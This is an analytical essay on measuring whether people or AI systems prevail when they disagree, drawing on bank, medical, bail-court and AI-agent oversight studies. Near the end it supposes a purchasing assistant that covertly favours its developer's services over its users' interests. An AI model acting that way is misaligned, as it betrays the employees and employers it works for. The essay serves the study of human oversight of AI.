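*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, had clinicians consult an AI system either before or after making their own diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the AI went second, but only 3 per cent when it went first. An auditor who saved only the answers the AI gave second would undercount disagreements and miss the clinician's influence on the AI.

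Taking more high-stakes cases means that the auditor can't simply add everything up at the end. Suppose the bank handles 9,000 small loans and 1,000 large ones, and the auditor samples 300 of each. Officer and program disagree on 60 of the small loans, and the officer prevails in 12. They disagree on 90 of the large ones, and the officer prevails in 63. The raw total is 75 out of 150, or 50 per cent. But each small loan in the sample stands for 30 loans and each large one for 3⅓, so the share for the whole bank is

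(12 × 30 + 63 × 3⅓) / (60 × 30 + 90 × 3⅓) = 570 / 2,100 ≈ 27%

Reporting the two groups separately (20 and 70 per cent) would be more informative, because officers here mostly lose on small loans and win on large ones.

### What an override log leaves out

The measure is

people's share = cases in which the person's initial view prevailed / all cases of initial disagreement

Cases where the person and the AI system agreed from the start don't count, for the same reason that a chamber of commerce gets no credit for winning what everybody wanted. The results of a simpler audit of 1,000 applications might look like this.

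| What happened | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Officer and program agreed from the start | 800 |
| Officer disagreed at first, then adopted the program's view | 120 |
| Officer overrode the program, and the override stood | 50 |
| Officer overrode the program, and someone later reversed the override | 30 |

The bank's log records the 80 overrides. Following them up would show that people prevailed in 50 of the 80, or 62.5 per cent. The full audit includes all 200 initial disagreements, and people prevailed in 50 of those, or 25 per cent. The log does not distinguish the 120 cases in which the officer gave way from the 800 in which the officer and the system agreed from the start.

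The log can also show a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a year later there are again 200 disagreements, but officers now give way in 160 and override the system in 40, and 30 of those overrides stand. The share based on the log has risen from 62.5 to 75 per cent, while the true share has fallen from 25 to 15 per cent.

Asking for the officer's view first takes time, and people who have written an answer down may be more reluctant to drop it. Never showing the recommendation in a random half of cases, then comparing the two halves, avoids that problem but gives only totals. If people disagree with 30 per cent of hidden recommendations and 24 per cent of visible ones, seeing the recommendation may have moved them from disagreement to agreement in 6 per cent of cases. It may also have done so in 10 per cent of cases and moved them from agreement to disagreement in another 4 per cent.

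### Giving way can be sensible

An officer may change her mind in 120 cases because she is in a hurry, because she is afraid of her manager, or because the program found missed payments she had overlooked. These changes all count the same in the measure, so an auditor has to score separately whether each final decision was right, preferably without knowing whether the officer or the program had favoured it.

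In the 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final diagnosis. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Of these, they adopted the AI's answer in 395, kept their own in 90 (18 per cent), and chose a third diagnosis in 14.

The doctors' final diagnosis was correct in 96 per cent of the cases in which they accepted the AI's answer, but in only 32 per cent of those in which they rejected it, so patients would have been worse off if the doctors had rejected it more often. Otology professors rejected the AI's answer more often than residents did (in 34 per cent of disagreements, against about 18), and even they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

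The study used stored images, so the clinicians may have deferred to the AI more easily than they would have with a patient in the room. The measure also leaves out 33 cases in the study in which the clinician and the AI first agreed on the correct diagnosis and the clinician then changed to a wrong one.

### Bail judges and risk scores

The best field evidence comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court dates or committing new crimes. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as requiring cash bail or releasing the person on a signed promise to return, but the judge may ignore it.

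*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received an algorithm's assessment only in even-numbered cases. The assessment seemed to make almost no difference to the judge, who asked for no more than a signature in 705 of 943 cases without it and 705 of 948 with it.

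There was some movement in both directions that these totals don't show. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for a larger trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties.

| Share of all cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
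| --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County: judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Dane County: judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Dane County: all disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah: judge harsher | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Utah: judge more lenient | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Utah: all disagreements | 57.7% | 51.7% |

The hidden column shows judges' independent views, although it comes from a separate group of cases. If no judge moved away from a recommendation after seeing it, judges in Dane County kept to their own view in 24.5/30.1, or about 81 per cent, of the cases in which they would have disagreed. In Utah the figure is about 90 per cent. These are rough estimates. The 5.6-point fall in Dane County has a standard error of 2.0, so judges there might have kept to their own view in about 70 to 95 per cent of disagreements.

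Here, though, simply counting agreements overstates the tool's influence. A judge who matches the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases seems to defer to it, but the Dane County judge matched it in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received the assessment followed it 70 per cent of the time, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' table gives that rate for the group that didn't receive it. The trials still fit the review's general conclusion that judges often override the tools, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions.

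The judge's order doesn't always determine the outcome either. In Utah, a later hearing could change it. A person the judge ordered released might also stay in jail because of an immigration hold or another charge. The trial's figures cover only the first decision.

#### A large study without an independent view

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, including 12 per cent of those where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention. They read a report containing the recommendation before deciding, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. If they would have disagreed with the algorithm in 20 per cent of cases, overriding it in 18 per cent means they prevailed in about 90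 per cent of disagreements, but if they would have disagreed in 45 per cent, they prevailed in only 40 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the recommendation swayed decisions. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switches from release to detention, and people just above and below that score should be fairly similar.

The override figures also depend on whether defendants can afford bail, because Angelova and colleagues count those who paid it as released and those who did not as detained. Two defendants given the same order by the same judge could therefore count as one override and one agreement if only one of them could afford bail.

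They mainly asked whether overrides improved decisions. This is hard to answer because nobody can observe whether people held in jail would have missed their court dates if released. They estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilful just for releasing fewer people. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

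In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes than letting the judge decide alone, mainly through unnecessary cash bail. Together, the two studies rule out any general claim that overriding is good or bad. They don't contradict each other, because they used different tools and different definitions of a mistake.

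Evidence from other fields is thinner. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. In child welfare, caseworkers' overrides may have made decisions more accurate. Neither finding shows how often people disagreed with the system but followed it anyway.

### Medical boards, radiologists and patients

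Hospitals often record a human opinion before anyone consults an AI system. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reviews studies of tumour boards, the groups of specialists who agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The AI's advice differed from the board's in 24 to 38 per cent of cases. In one study, researchers showed the board the AI's advice on the disputed cases, and the board changed its recommendation in about half of them, so the doctors' original view prevailed in the other half. Only that study reported how often the board changed its recommendation, and all the changes concerned treatment after surgery for one stage of colon cancer.

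An auditor could copy a design from breast screening and run the AI silently. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the AI's results had no effect on care. This design gives independent positions from people and the AI on every case, but neither side can prevail over the other. The trial also found that the AI needed a new threshold for the new patients. The AI's position depends on where somebody sets the threshold, so an audit has to record that setting.

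In the other design, people judge each case first and the AI checks it afterwards. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, added an AI system to the usual double reading of each scan to flag cases for further review. The team included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops such systems. An auditor could then count how often the arbitrators sided with the first readers.

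Much larger studies do not always show whose judgment prevailed when a person and an AI system disagreed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists could have reached the higher rate either by deferring to the AI or by using it to catch a few oversights.

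A radiologist who overrides an AI may still fail to persuade the patient. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a web experiment, asked participants to imagine receiving lung scan results and choose between waiting six months and having more tests at once. When there was no AI, 63 per cent followed the radiologist. When the AI's assessment was more worrying than the radiologist's, 48 per cent did. A hospital's log would record the radiologist's override as final, although the patient might have had the tests anyway.

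Some people have no view to record. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians, some participants had not made a plan when they saw the AI's and simply adopted it. An audit needs to record these cases as "no view yet", separately from those in which the person and the AI reached the same answer independently. Participants also often agreed with a piece of AI information and then denied that it had influenced them. They may have been right, but as with Mayor Lee's memories of urban renewal, an auditor would want more than their word for it.

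### AI agents

An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may make hundreds of small choices in an hour, and the person who set the task sees few of them. Companies that build agents publish some figures on human involvement, but those figures don't show what the person would have chosen.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic takes this to mean that, as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

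Interruptions are a poor guide to disagreement. About 32 per cent of them were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help to go on alone. If those proportions also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns. Disagreement also goes unrecorded when a user sees a plan she wouldn't have chosen and lets it run.

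Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of the actions taken through its public interface had a human involved in some way. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among the company's own researchers over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents still needed steering on long tasks. But an intervention could be a hint, a correction or a change of mind by the researcher, and the figure counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with ten. It also leaves out failed tasks. If a researcher disagreed with the agent's whole approach, stopped it and did the work herself, the task would probably not count as a success, so the figure may miss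 some of the sharpest disagreements.

Auditors could do better with little extra effort. When an agent is about to propose a plan, the software could ask a random sample of users to type what they would do before showing them the proposal. Sampling by stakes would also help. Anthropic judged that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8 per cent of the total, so an auditor could examine a large share of these and a tiny share of the rest.

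### Options that the system framed

When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35 per cent) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then formally makes the decision. But suppose the bank's program offers a loan officer three sets of terms, at 8, 9 and 10 per cent interest, when she would have lent at 6, and she picks 8. The log would record a free human choice, even though the program had excluded the rate she initially preferred.

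An auditor can catch this by asking what terms she wants before she sees the menu, then checking whether the menu included them. If it did, and the program had ranked another option first, her choice is an ordinary win. If her terms were missing, she lost, even if she chose the option closest to them.

Disagreements are harder to find when the AI system makes a shortlist. Suppose a hiring program picks 10 of 400 applicants, and the manager chooses whom to interview from those 10. To find the disagreements, the auditor has to show her some of the rejected applicants without saying that the program rejected them. If she would have interviewed 5 of a random 50, that suggests she would have interviewed about 39 of all 390 rejected applicants.

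The form of the advice also affects decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. So the judges weren't simply learning more about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if it goes badly.

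### Decisions that no person reviewed

If nobody looks at a decision, nobody disagrees with it, and the measure leaves it out. This can make people look more influential as they do less. Suppose the bank's program also settles 4,000 small applications by itself. The auditor gives a random 200 of them to an officer, without the program's answer, and she decides 30 differently. That is 15 per cent, or about 600 of the 4,000. Adding these to the 200 disagreements in the reviewed cases gives

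50 / (200 + 600) = 6.25%

instead of 25. Blind review can thus recover some of what a decisional study would otherwise miss, as the critics of Dahl's method complained it did with demands that nobody voiced.

An audit should report both percentages, not only the lower one, because they measure different things. The officer formed those 30 opinions for the auditor and never tried to act on them. The bank's managers may also have had good reasons to let the program handle small loans. In that case a person did make a decision, about the rule rather than about each loan, and the auditor should check whether managers look at the results and could still change the rule.

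### Whom the system acts for

The position attributed so far to the program often belongs to somebody. The Public Safety Assessment's scores are calculated the same way everywhere, and a foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for the scientists who constructed them. But each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning scores into a recommendation, and the formula includes local judgements about how much risk to accept. When a Utah judge requires cash bail from someone recommended for release, the judge may be disagreeing with the people who chose that formula.

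This may help explain why recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and usually more lenient in Utah. The judges may also have differed, and the trials can't separate the two explanations.

People other than the decision-maker can also affect how often a recommendation is followed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. An auditor who compared only the judge and the algorithm would conclude that the algorithm had gained influence and then lost it, but the judges' fear of voters better explains the change.

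To sort this out, the auditor also needs to know what whoever deployed the system would have decided. In the bank's 1,000 applications, the program's answer prevailed over the officer's initial view in 150 cases, including the 30 reversed overrides. The auditor could ask the head of lending, who sets the rules, to decide those 150 applications without seeing the other answers. Suppose she agrees with the program in 135. In those cases, the program applied the bank's policy over the officer's view. In the other 15, neither she nor the officer wanted the outcome.

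A developer's interests are harder to detect, because the customer may not know about them. An assistant that buys computer services for a company might favour its own developer's services. Both the employee who uses the assistant and the employer who pays for it could then lose to the developer. An auditor would need to see the developer's instructions, or give the same purchasing tasks to assistants from several developers and compare their choices.

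Kulveit and colleagues note that debate about AI has often focused on power concentrating among a small group of people, and they ask readers to also consider that people might hand much of it to AI systems. The loan officer loses to the program either way, so her record alone can't show which is happening. The head of lending's answers help, because the 135 cases fit the first description and the 15 are candidates for the second. But 15 may be too low. If the head of lending has spent years reading the program's recommendations, some of her own views about who deserves a loan may have come from it.
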